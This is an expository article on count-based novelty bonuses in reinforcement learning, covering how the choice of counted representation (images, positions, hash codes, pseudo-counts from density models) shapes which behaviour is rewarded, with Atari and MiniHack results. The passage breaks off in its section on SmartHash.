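# State representations in count-based novelty and which changes they reward

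## Visit counts, novelty bonuses and the choice of what counts as a state

Count-based exploration is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. These methods give the program an extra reward for reaching situations it has rarely visited, which they measure by counting visits. Counting requires a rule for when two situations are the same. Two photographs of a room taken a second apart may differ in thousands of pixels, while a floor plan marking the robot's position stays the same. The choice of which representation to count determines whether the program is rewarded for seeing new things, going to new places or changing the world.

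The program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) describes the standard setup. At each time step, the agent observes the condition of the environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the average value of the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. An episode is one run of this cycle from a starting condition to an end, after which the environment resets.

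The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including whatever the agent cannot perceive. An observation is what the agent's sensors or screen show at that moment. The two are the same in small textbook problems, but they differ when the agent has a camera that faces only one way. Much of the literature uses "state" for both, even where the input is a screen image.

### The bonus and its square root

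An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find better rewards, but it also has to use what it has already found. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) illustrates this trade-off with a row of slot machines whose average payoffs are unknown. For each machine, the gambler computes an interval that very probably contains the true average, then plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. That upper end can be high because the machine pays well or because the gambler has rarely tried it, and either is a good reason to play it.

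The width of the interval depends on the visit count. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed one after n plays, with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, that margin is about 0.68 after 4 plays, 0.14 after 100 and 0.07 after 400. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of an average of n draws is the variance of one draw divided by n. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving it takes four times as many visits.

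Strehl and Littman carry the idea over to a Markov decision process, an environment with finitely many states and actions in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state s and the action a. Their algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus) records how often the agent has taken each action in each state, N(s,a), together with the average reward R̂ and the observed frequencies T̂ of the states that followed. It then solves

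Q̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q̃(s′,a′) + β/√N(s,a)

where the sum runs over next states s′, the maximum over next actions a′, and Q̃ is the estimated long-run value of taking a in s. The agent takes the action with the highest Q̃. The last term is the exploration bonus. Because the middle term passes value back from later states to earlier ones, a little-tried action five steps away also raises the value of the steps that lead to it, and the agent will travel to it on purpose.

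Strehl and Littman set the constant β to √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2)/(1 − γ), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and m is the number of visits after which the algorithm stops updating its record of a state-action pair. With this β, the estimate Q̃ very probably never falls below the true optimal value. Because of this optimism, at each step the agent either does nearly as well as possible or has a good chance of reaching a pair it has little data on, which adds to its data. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent falls short of the optimum by more than ε on only a limited number of steps, which grows as |S|²|A|/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors. The square root in the bonus β/√N also matters. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus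 bounded by β/N can support this kind of guarantee, because it shrinks before the agent has explored enough.

The guarantee depends on the square of the number of states, which is enormous when each state is an image from a camera or screen. A grid of only ten by ten black-or-white pixels allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰. Bellemare and colleagues observe that in large domains the current state's visit count is almost always zero. The bonus is then about the same at every step, so in an episode of fixed length it adds about the same total to every policy and gives no reason to prefer one to another. For example, a corridor that the agent has walked a thousand times, each time in slightly different light, earns as large a bonus as a door that it has just opened.

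### Counting φ(s) instead of s

The remedy is to count something coarser than the raw input. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, write the bonus as

r⁺(s) = β/√n(φ(s))

where φ, the counted representation, turns each state or observation into an item, and n is the number of times that item has occurred. Two inputs with the same φ are the same item. At every step the tally of the current item rises by one; the agent trains on the ordinary reward plus r⁺, and the researchers judge it on the ordinary reward alone. Tang and colleagues used hash codes, short discrete codes for the input, as their φ. Bellemare and colleagues kept no table and instead inferred a "pseudo-count" from a model of how probable each image is.

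The formula differs from that of MBIE-EB by only one symbol, but part of the original argument no longer applies. Tang and colleagues count states rather than state-action pairs; counting pairs brought them no significant gain, possibly because a partly random policy tries most actions in a new state anyway. Their agent also does not re-solve a model of the world at each step, so it has to reach a new item by chance before the bonus for that item can influence it. And the bonus now tracks the agent's uncertainty only where the states that φ merges behave alike. If φ assigns the same item to a room with a locked door and the same room with the door unlocked, a hundred visits to the locked version lower the bonus for the unlocked one, even though the agent has learned nothing about it.

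The reward for the same action also falls as the visit count rises. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, point out that an agent without access to the counts cannot see why its reward changes, and they propose including the counts, or a summary of them, in its input. Their bonus depends on the state an action leads to. They also describe a harsher variant that gives a reward of 1 on the first visit to a state and 0 afterwards.

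The granularity of φ is how finely it divides states. At one extreme, φ is constant, so there is only one item to count and the bonus shrinks at the same rate whatever the agent does. At the other extreme, φ leaves the image unchanged and nearly every item occurs once. Tang and colleagues want "distant" states to be counted separately and "similar" ones to be merged. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify in what respect states should be similar. Two robot positions a metre apart are distant on the floor plan but may give almost the same view.

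### Lifetime and episodic counts

The designer must also decide whether counts accumulate over all of training (lifetime counts) or reset at the start of each episode (episodic counts). *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared a lifetime bonus of 1/√N with an episodic bonus that gives a reward of 1 the first time an item occurs in the episode. The experiments used MiniHack, a collection of small grid worlds built on the computer game NetHack. In its MultiRoom task, the agent must cross several rooms to reach a goal without touching walls of lava.

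With the agent's coordinates as φ, the lifetime bonus gave an average reward of 0.99 when every episode used the same map, 0.59 with three maps in rotation, 0.23 with five, 0.02 with ten, and 0.00 with a new map every episode. The episodic bonus stayed between 0.78 and 0.98 throughout. Because the goal moves from map to map, the agent may need to return to coordinates whose lifetime bonus ran out long ago. The episodic bonus did worse in a task with many corridors, most of them dead ends. An agent with time for only one corridor per episode gets the same episodic bonus in any of them, so it has no reason to try a different one next time. The episodic bonus averaged 0.10 there, with wide variation between runs, against 0.96 for the lifetime bonus. The product of the two bonuses scored between 0.83 and 0.99 in the four settings where Henaff and colleagues tried it.

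In the same experiments, Henaff and colleagues changed φ on MultiRoom with endless new maps. They replaced the coordinates with the text message that the game displays, such as "The door opens!", and kept the lifetime count. The average reward rose from 0.00 to 0.99. Both averages cover only five training runs, but the spread was at most 0.01 for each. A message about an opening door marks progress on every map, unlike a pair of coordinates, which marks it on only one. However, such a φ builds in the designer's knowledge of the task. Henaff and colleagues did not use counts for photographic input because they consider counts meaningless for images of that size.

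### A room with a window, a door and a vase

Game scores show whether a φ helps with the game's own task, but the behaviour that a φ itself rewards is easier to see in a small imaginary case. A robot stands in a room with a window onto a street, a door that it can open and shut, and a vase that it can break. Nobody else is in the room, and the door and the vase move only when the robot moves them. The robot carries a camera that turns independently of its wheels. Four candidates for φ are the camera image, the robot's position, its position together with the condition of the door and the vase, and the condition of the door and the vase alone. The last has only four possible values, because the door is either open or shut and the vase is either whole or broken.

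An event can earn a bonus if it takes the agent to a different item, which may then have a low count.

| Event | Camera image | Robot's position | Position, door and vase | Door and vase alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car passes | Yes, if the window is in view | No | No | No |
| The camera turns | Yes | No | No | No |
| The robot moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The door opens | Yes, if the door is in view | No, but new positions lie beyond it | Yes | Yes |
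| The vase breaks in view | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The vase breaks out of view | Not until the camera faces the pieces | No | Yes | Yes |

A change earns no extra bonus if φ maps the states before and after it to the same value. When visits are counted by position, a robot that smashes a vase gets the same bonus as it would for standing in that spot without breaking it, and the count for the spot rises by one as usual. The bonus neither rewards nor penalizes breaking the vase. If the vase stands in the way to an unvisited corner, the quickest route may go through it.

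When changes that happen on their own alter the value of φ, the bonus rewards watching or waiting. If the count is over images, each car that passes the window produces one or more new images, so a robot parked facing the window earns the bonus without doing anything else. If φ were instead a direct reading of the traffic, say from the simulator that runs the street, the robot could earn the same bonus with its camera against the wall.

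When φ separates changes that only the agent can cause, the bonus rewards acting. If φ records only the door and the vase, a robot that stays still gets a smaller bonus with every step, and it can reach another counted state only by opening or shutting the door or breaking the vase. Acting need not alter the room, since turning the camera or rolling into a corner is also an action.

*How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a rescue robot that has to cover unknown terrain to find an injured person. The paper uses entropy, which is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly over all the possibilities, instead of counts, but the same contrast applies to both. Rewarding varied observations favours swinging the camera in every direction, while rewarding varied positions favours covering ground and turning the camera only as much as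 helps the robot avoid getting stuck.

A bonus is observation-seeking if the agent can earn it by seeing new things without changing the world, as with the image count in the room. A bonus is world-altering if the agent earns it by changing the environment, as with the count of door and vase alone. The position count falls between the two, because the robot has to move but can visit every spot in the room and leave the door shut and the vase whole. Adding the door and the vase to the position gives a mixed bonus. The robot can earn it for a while just by driving around and then, once it has been everywhere, by changing something and driving around again.

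### Where the division breaks down

An image count can still reward the robot for breaking the vase. Suppose the street is quiet and the robot has already photographed the room many times from every spot and angle. No earlier image shows the pieces of a broken vase, so once the vase breaks, every view that includes them counts as a new item. If breaking the vase is the easiest remaining way to get new images, the bonus rewards it. The size of the reward depends on how many items the breakage makes new, which the section on irreversible changes works out. The same bonus can be harmless on a busy afternoon, when the street provides a steady supply of new images.

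Counting true states instead of images does not make a bonus world-altering either. The true state includes the cars in the street and the direction of the camera, so the bonus also rewards changes in those. Even a count of door and vase states alone rewards action only because we assume that nothing but the robot moves them. If a draught sometimes blows the door shut, or a cat can reach the vase, the robot can reach some new states by waiting.

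There is a theorem that seems at first to close the gap between observations and states. In a second paper, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, ask how far varied observations guarantee varied states. ("POMDP" stands for partially observable Markov decision process, an environment whose state the agent perceives only through observations.) They prove that

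H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X|S)

Here H(S) is the entropy of the true states that the agent visits, and H(X) is the entropy of its observations. H(X|S) is sensor noise, the average randomness of the observation once the state is fixed. For a noise-free camera this term is zero, so states must be at least as varied as images. Varied states do not guarantee varied observations, however. If every state produced the same observation, every policy would score equally on observations, however little of the environment it reached. The inequality also sets a lower bound only on the variety of the state as a whole, not on that of any particular part. A robot that spins on the spot passes through many full states, because its camera heading is part of the state, so the inequality can be satisfied while the door stays shut and the vase untouched.

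A designer who cares about the door and the vase therefore has to include them in φ explicitly, and then needs a way to detect their state. In a simulator, the true state may be available during training. Outside one, the agent has to infer the state from its sensor readings. In *How to Explore with Belief*, Zamboni and colleagues have the agent maintain a belief, a probability for each possible state, and reward variety among states drawn at random from that belief. The agent can then earn more reward by making itself less certain, which they call the hallucination problem. In the draughty room, a robot that turns its camera away from the door can no longer tell whether the door is open. The door is then open in some states drawn from its belief and shut in others, so the reward rises although the door has not moved. To fix this, they subtract a penalty for uncertain beliefs, which makes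 looking at the door worthwhile again.

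## Pseudo-counts computed from screen images

Bellemare and colleagues used a density model instead of a hand-designed φ like the one in the example of the room with the door and the vase. The model assigns a probability to each observation given those seen so far. From these probabilities they compute a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has in effect already seen an image. An image that has never occurred can have a pseudo-count well above zero if the model has learned from similar ones. The density model therefore determines the degree to which different images count as the same.

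### From two probabilities to a count

Let ρ be the probability that the model assigns to an image, and ρ′ the probability it would assign after training on that image once more. Bellemare and colleagues ask which table of counts would produce the same two numbers. If the image had occurred N̂ times in n̂ observations, one more sighting would add one to both, so

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

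The first equation gives N̂ = ρn̂. Putting this into the second gives ρ′(n̂ + 1) = ρn̂ + 1, so n̂ = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the probabilities come from an ordinary table of counts, the pseudo-count should equal the actual count. For an image seen twice in 100 observations, ρ = 2/100, and seeing it once more gives ρ′ = 3/101. Then 1 − ρ′ is 98/101 and ρ′ − ρ is 98/10,100, so the pseudo-count total n̂ is 100 and the image's pseudo-count N̂ is 2.

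The probability of a whole image is tiny, so 1 − ρ′ is almost exactly 1 and the formula reduces to N̂ ≈ 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1). The pseudo-count therefore depends only on the relative rise from ρ to ρ′. It is about 10 if training on the image once more would raise its probability by 10%, and about 1 if it would double the probability. The formula needs a model whose probability for an image never falls when it trains on that image, because a fall would make the pseudo-count negative.

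The bonus is β/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count and β is 0.05 in the main experiments. It is 0.5 for a pseudo-count of 0, about 0.05 for 1 and 0.005 for 100. Bellemare and colleagues also tried a bonus based on 1/N̂, but the inverse square root did better across 60 games after 200 million frames. They suspect that the 1/N̂ bonus falls too abruptly.

### What a pixel model finds familiar

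The experiments used Atari 2600 games, whose raw frames have 210 × 160 coloured pixels. Bellemare and colleagues converted each frame to grey, shrank it to 42 × 42 pixels and kept eight shades, which lost detail but left objects recognizable. That still allows about 10¹⁵⁹³ different frames, far too many to store a count for each in a table.

The density model is context tree switching (CTS), a statistical method for predicting sequences. Each of the 1,764 pixel positions has its own predictor, which estimates the pixel's shade from up to four neighbours, one to the left and three above. The probability of a frame is the product of its pixel probabilities. The model ignores the order in which frames arrive. It was cruder than the neural image models of its time, but it learns very quickly, which matters because a novelty bonus has to respond to the first few sightings.

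Such a product can give a positive pseudo-count to a combination that has never occurred. Suppose a smaller model tracks only the robot's position and the door, and multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. In 100 observations, the robot has stood in a certain spot 50 times and the door has been open 10 times, but never both at once. The model gives the combination a probability of ρ = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Observing the combination once would raise the two factors to 51/101 and 11/101, whose product is ρ′ ≈ 0.055. The pseudo-count is then about 9.5, although the true joint count is 0.

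With β = 0.05, this unseen combination earns a bonus of about 0.016, a thirtieth of what a pseudo-count of zero would earn. The pseudo-count grows even while the combination stays unseen, reaching about 95 after 1,000 observations in the same proportions. The first observation of an open door still earns the full bonus, because a value that has never occurred has probability zero under this model. The product model gives little reward for driving around again after each change, which a joint count of position, door and vase would reward.

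CTS is a richer factored model than this, so the figures are only an illustration. Its predictors can learn which shades go together in neighbouring pixels, but each predictor uses only adjacent pixels. If unchanging background separates the player from a door, the model cannot represent that a particular combination of the two has never appeared. Bellemare and colleagues prove that under a factored model the ratio of pseudo-count to real count converges to a constant, which may differ from frame to frame. The proof covers only frames that keep recurring, so it does not apply to combinations that have never occurred.

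As they note, a frame is also an observation and not a state, though in many games it is informative enough to guide exploration. A door the player opened two rooms ago affects the bonus only if it shows on the current screen.

### Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge

Bellemare and colleagues first tested the counts without using them as a reward. In the game Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a busy road, and after each crossing the chicken reappears at the bottom. A fixed script left it waiting for 250,000 frames, drove it upwards for 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The researchers tracked one pseudo-count for the chicken at its starting position and another for the chicken at the top of the screen. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times.

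The pseudo-count for the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing and stayed below that of the starting position throughout, so the two were in the right order. Both grew roughly in line with the real counts but were only a fraction of their size, and the ratio between the two pseudo-counts also differed from the real ratio. During the second waiting phase, when the chicken crossed nothing, the pseudo-count for the top of the screen still rose slightly. Bellemare and colleagues attribute this to structure that the two situations share. It is the same effect as in the small example, but on a real screen.

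The same merging helps when the background keeps changing. The cars in Freeway are in different places in almost every frame, so nearly every frame would be new if exact images were counted. The pseudo-count of the starting position nevertheless rose steadily while the chicken waited there. For the robot at the window, this suggests that a density model would soon stop rewarding ordinary traffic, once cars had appeared at each point of the pane, but would still give a bonus for an unusual vehicle.

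The main result came from Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are rare and the first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open one of two doors. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had reached 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, when one run was consistently scoring 6,600. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero.

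The bonus has no term for keys or doors, but it still leads the agent to use keys, because a new room fills the screen with unfamiliar pixels and the agent can get there only by using a key. The changes it makes to the game world are therefore steps towards new images. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) makes the same observation about a different image-based bonus, the error of a neural network that learns to imitate a fixed random network. An agent trained on that bonus alone, without reward for game points, still collected some points because keys lead to new rooms, and one run found 21 rooms. If the doors were open from the start, the same bonus would give the agent less reason to interact with objects.

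Despite this success, the choice of representation also remained unexplained. Under the heading "Induced metric", Bellemare and colleagues write that they "did not address the question of where the generalization comes from". The density model implies some measure of distance between images, and they left studying it to future work.

### A better image model

Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, asked whether a more accurate density model improves exploration. They replaced CTS with a small version of PixelCNN, a neural network that also predicts pixels one after another but applies what it learns in one part of the screen to the rest. CTS uses a separate predictor for each position, so an object that is familiar on the left of the screen still counts as new on the right.

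A neural network fits the theory of pseudo-counts less well. It trains best with a constant step size, so the rise from ρ to ρ′ does not shrink with repeated visits as the formula requires, and sometimes an update lowers the probability. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore work with the prediction gain, PG = log ρ′ − log ρ. They set negative gains to zero and define

N̂ = 1/(exp(c · PG/√n) − 1)

where n is the number of training steps so far and c is a constant, usually 0.1. If the gain for some image stays the same, its pseudo-count still grows roughly as √n. Part of what this formula counts is therefore the passage of training time.

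Both agents used DQN, a standard method that learns the value of each action with a neural network. The figures below are the highest scores over 150 million frames, averaged over three runs, on the seven games that the researchers class as hardest to explore. The scores without a bonus come from earlier published work.

| Game | DQN, no bonus | DQN with CTS | DQN with PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
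| Freeway | 30.8 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 498 | 859 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Pitfall! | −286 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Solaris | 3,483 | 2,864 | 5,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 82 | 1,356 |

PixelCNN reached a higher maximum score than CTS in 52 of 57 games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge, the game that had made pseudo-counts known. Sharing predictors across the screen explains only part of the difference. When Ostrovski and colleagues also gave CTS shared predictors, it did less harm in games where points are frequent, such as Q*bert and Zaxxon, but still performed much worse than PixelCNN in Gravitar, Private Eye and Venture.

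The CTS and PixelCNN agents both learned from the total reward that actually followed an action as well as from DQN's usual one-step estimates. This quickly spreads a short-lived bonus back to earlier actions. In the hardest of the games where points are rare, neither the PixelCNN bonus nor this change to the learning rule made a significant difference alone, but together they produced rapid progress.

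Because the PixelCNN network keeps a constant step size, the agent continues to earn some bonus for a sudden change of scene, such as entering another room, long after first seeing it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent routinely returned to the right-hand side of one room. Ostrovski and colleagues say that it did so without any prospect of points, just to "take in the sights". This is a clear case of observation-seeking, but they consider it useful because such places serve as milestones from which the agent can go further.

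### The later re-evaluation

The early comparisons changed the learning algorithm, the amount of training and the bonus at once. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues varied only the bonus in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021, first presented in 2020). They added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, and trained it for 200 million frames. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates best and occasionally a random one.

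In Montezuma's Revenge, the 2016 CTS bonus and the newer PixelCNN and random network distillation bonuses all averaged close to 5,000 points over five runs, far above the baseline. In the six other hard games, Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference between the bonuses and ε-greedy exploration, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy did significantly better. In five games from an older training set, four of which are easy to explore, CTS did worse than the baseline in all but Seaquest. Neither retuning the bonuses on other games nor training for a billion frames changed the overall pattern. They conclude that better agents may account for much of the recent progress in Montezuma's Revenge that researchers had credited to better exploration.

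*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) gives this limited support. Its agent, DreamerV2, learns a model of the game and has no exploration bonus, yet it matched one of the bonuses that Taïga and colleagues had tested. However, that bonus was the weakest of theirs in Montezuma's Revenge, only a little above the baseline. Later work has far surpassed the 2016 scores. *First return, then explore* (2020), which presents an archive-based method, describes fixing a bug that appears in Montezuma's Revenge once a score passes a million, a figure no earlier work had come near.

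Rewarding pixel novelty produced a large gain in Montezuma's Revenge, where new images happen to lie behind the obstacles that the player has to overcome. In the re-evaluation, the same measure did little elsewhere, so the gain does not show that pixel novelty is a good general measure of progress.

Researchers still use pseudo-counts, but often with estimators that need less computation. *SUN* (2026) describes a buffer of past states that stores, for each entry, the number of entries within a fixed radius, including itself. The designer therefore chooses the measure of distance between states, which CTS left implicit. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses a coin-flipping network, a method from 2023. Each time an item occurs, the network trains to predict a new random string of +1s and −1s. Its best prediction is the average of all the strings for that item. After n occurrences,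 the average square of the entries in that prediction is about 1/n, and the square root of this value is the usual bonus. Hash codes are another alternative.

### The alarm and the display

Experiments in games cannot show whether a count leads an agent to informative experience, because the agent may fail through poor learning rather than a poor reward. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett separate these causes in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (preprint, October 2026) by constructing an environment simple enough that they can prove which behaviour earns the largest possible bonus.

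A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays off afterwards. Play keeps the display running but does not reveal whether the alarm will ring. In both modes, the agent then observes the display and the alarm in turn.

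Each observation is labeled 0, 1, 2 or 3. A silent alarm and a display that is off both give 0, and a ringing alarm gives 1. A running display gives 0 or 1 at random after one button and 2 or 3 at random after the other. Inspection gives 0 or 1 if the alarm will never ring and 2 or 3 if it will. The display's rule is known in advance and is unrelated to the alarm, so there is nothing to learn from watching the display.

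The bonus for a label that has occurred N times is 1/√(N + 1), where N + 1 is the label's pseudo-count. Viteri and colleagues use a density model that begins with one imaginary sighting of each label, so after t observations it assigns the label a probability of (N + 1)/(t + 4). One more sighting would change this to (N + 2)/(t + 5). Setting these equal to the two fractions in the definition gives N̂ = N + 1.

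The proof compares total bonuses over H steps. A label that occurs k times contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√k, which is between 2√(k + 1) − 2 and 2√k. Spreading the observations over several labels increases the total, because each label's bonus starts at 1. After inspection, at most two observations in the entire run can differ from 0, namely the initial answer and a single ring. The total is therefore at most 2√H + 2.

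An agent that plays and always presses the second button gets a 2 or a 3 at about half the steps and nearly always a 0 at the rest. Its total bonus is at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4, which is more than any inspecting agent can earn when the horizon H is 64 or more. At H = 64, adding up the bonuses directly gives at least 19.5 for play and at most 16.6 for inspection. Every policy that maximizes the total bonus over a horizon of 64 or more therefore skips inspection.

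An agent that skips inspection loses information it cannot recover. Even after a million steps in which the alarm stays silent, it cannot tell whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any rule it uses to guess is wrong at least half the time in the worst case. An agent that has inspected, by contrast, could imitate the missing display by tossing coins.

In the 2016 paper, Bellemare and colleagues prove that for density models built as weighted mixtures, the information gained from an image, measured by how far the weights shift, is at most 1/√N̂. They take this to suggest that a pseudo-count bonus leads to behaviour at least as exploratory as a bonus for information gain. But the information in their theorem is about how often images occur. For the alarm, Viteri and colleagues also examine a reward for information about which world the agent is in, and this reward favours inspection over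 any finite number of steps. A pseudo-count bonus can be at least as large as the density model's information gain and still draw the agent away from the one fact it could have learned about the machine.

The proof concerns exact optima in an environment designed to separate the two kinds of reward, and it does not show how an agent trained on a pseudo-count would perform. The density model is a tally of four labels rather than a learned model of images, and the bonus omits the small constant that Bellemare and colleagues add. The preference also depends on the finite horizon. Over an unlimited run, every policy collects an infinite total bonus and an average of zero per step, so neither mode earns more.

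The choice of φ matters here too. If φ mapped everything the display shows after the first step to a single item, the two modes would earn almost the same total, and the agent would no longer be rewarded for keeping the display running. To choose such a φ, the designer would have to know beforehand that the display is noise. Even then, the count would give the agent hardly any reason to inspect.

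## Hash codes and the choice of features in Montezuma's Revenge

A hash code makes explicit which images are treated as alike, because all inputs with the same code share one counter. In a density model, this is implicit in the probabilities. Tang and colleagues compared several hash codes. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also changed a single entry of the code and kept the rest of the agent the same, which gives unusually direct evidence about what to count.

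### How SimHash assigns a code

SimHash, the simplest of their codes, is

φ(s) = sgn(A g(s))

The function g turns the input into a list of D numbers, such as the brightness of D pixels. A is a table of random numbers with k rows and D columns, which the program draws once from a standard normal distribution and then keeps fixed. For each row, the program multiplies each number by the matching number in the list and adds up the products. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each sum, so the code is a string of k plus and minus signs.

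Suppose that an image has three pixels and that k is 3. For one random choice of A, three images give these sums:

| Row of A | Image (9, 2, 1) | Image (8, 2, 1) | Image (1, 2, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1.2, 0.3) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| (−0.7, 0.4, 1.1) | −4.4 | −3.7 | 10.0 |
| (0.2, 1.5, −0.9) | 3.9 | 3.7 | −4.9 |
| Code | + − + | + − + | + + − |

The images (9, 2, 1) and (8, 2, 1) share a code, so they share a counter. If the agent sees one and then the other, the counter is 2 and the bonus for the second image is β/√2, about 0.71β, although the agent has never seen that image before. The image (1, 2, 9) has its own counter, so the agent receives the full β the first time it sees it.

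Each row of A defines a plane through the origin, and the sign shows which side of the plane an input is on. Two inputs get different signs only if the plane passes between them. For a random plane, the probability of this is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs, so all k signs agree with probability (1 − θ/π)ᵏ. The number k therefore sets the granularity. The two similar images are about 1.7 degrees apart, so they get the same code for 97% of random tables when k is 3, 9% when k is 256, and less than 1% when k is 512.

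SimHash treats two states as similar when the angle between the lists of numbers that represent them is small. A key disappearing and an enemy moving a short way can change this angle by similar amounts, in which case SimHash treats the two changes alike.

To save computation, Tang and colleagues counted codes without storing each one. They treated each code as a whole number, divided it by each of six primes just below a million, and kept a counter for each remainder. They took the smallest of the code's six counters as its count. Different codes can share counters, so a count may be too high but never too low. In the game Frostbite, a table that stored every code gave similar scores but took 2.7 times as much computation. Researchers still use SimHash to hash panoramic views of a scene and, in *CDE* (2025), the internal activations of a language model.

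### Pixels, a coarse grid and a learned code

Tang and colleagues tried three inputs to the hash in Atari games. The simplest was the screen image, shrunk to 52 × 52 pixels, with k = 256.

BASS (Basic Abstraction of the ScreenShots) is a hand-designed summary of the screen. It divides the screen into squares of 20 × 20 pixels, averages each colour channel within a square and rounds the average down to one of 20 levels. The code usually changes when an object crosses into another square, but not when it moves within one square against a plain background. The design assumes that objects are large and of one colour, and that winning depends mostly on where they are and how they move.

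The learned code came from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. This one compressed each image to 256 numbers between 0 and 1, which the program rounded to bits and shortened to 64 signs with SimHash. An autoencoder can store information in differences that rounding removes, such as the difference between 0.6 and 0.7. Tang and colleagues therefore added random noise of up to 0.3 to each number during training, so that the network could reliably reconstruct two images only if their numbers were far apart.

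The autoencoder keeps training while the agent plays, so the code for the same image can change. The image then counts as new even though nothing on the screen has changed. Shortening the code makes this rarer.

In every version, the agent learned with TRPO, an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps from newly collected experience. The scores after 50 million time steps are averages over three runs for the autoencoder and five for the rest.

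| Game | No bonus | Pixels | BASS | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.5 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 4,683 | 3,150 | 5,214 |
| Gravitar | 486 | 468 | 604 | 482 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 238 | 75 |
| Solaris | 2,758 | 2,897 | 1,201 | 4,467 |
| Venture | 121 | 263 | 616 | 445 |

No input was best in all six games. BASS did best in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, and Tang and colleagues credit it with capturing object locations better, but in Solaris it scored less than half as much as the agent without a bonus.

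All three Montezuma scores are far below the 3,439 that Bellemare and colleagues had reached with pseudo-counts. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to TRPO, which does not reuse old experience and so learns little from a very rare reward. As evidence, they cite A3C+, an agent that also learns only from fresh experience and scored 142 with the same pseudo-count bonus. The counted representation is therefore only one cause of the low scores. Researchers still test new bonuses on the game, for instance in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025).

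### Codes that are too coarse or too fine

Tang and colleagues also ran the pixel version with five values of k. They lowered β as k grew to keep the average bonus about the same size.

| k | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 3,326 | 4,029 | 3,932 | 4,683 | 1,117 |
| Venture | 0 | 218 | 142 | 263 | 306 |

With 16 signs there are only 65,536 codes, so situations that differ in important ways share a counter. With 512 signs, the Frostbite score falls well below the 2,869 that the agent reached without any bonus. According to Tang and colleagues, the code then captures trivial details of the image, so every state looks new and equally worth exploring. Under the angle formula, doubling k squares the probability that two images share a code, so a 9% probability falls to less than 1%.

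In Venture, 512 signs gave the highest score, so the best number of signs depends on the game, and it may also depend on the input. In a larger test on Frostbite, with 30 runs per setting, the agent received the contents of the console's memory instead of images. Finer codes generally did better, up to the largest k tested, 256. The best setting averaged 7,849, compared with 397 without a bonus. Raising β eightfold from that setting lowered the average to 374, because the bonus then outweighed the game's own points.

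In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) compared images with compact descriptions of the type, colour and status of the objects in view. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. Counting the descriptions gave the best returns in all four environments, including one in which the agent must find a key to unlock a door. When the agent received images, they passed these through a neural network and then SimHash before counting them, and the bonus did poorly in most environments. They blame pixel detail irrelevant to the task. But the policy also had to learn from the images, and a bonus based on prediction errors did poorly with them too, so the hash was probably not the only problem.

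### SmartHash and the moving enemies

In further experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, Tang and colleagues gave the policy the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. This change alone raised the score from 238 to 2,500, while the counts still used BASS. They then replaced BASS with SmartHash, a code they built by hand from bytes whose meaning they knew.

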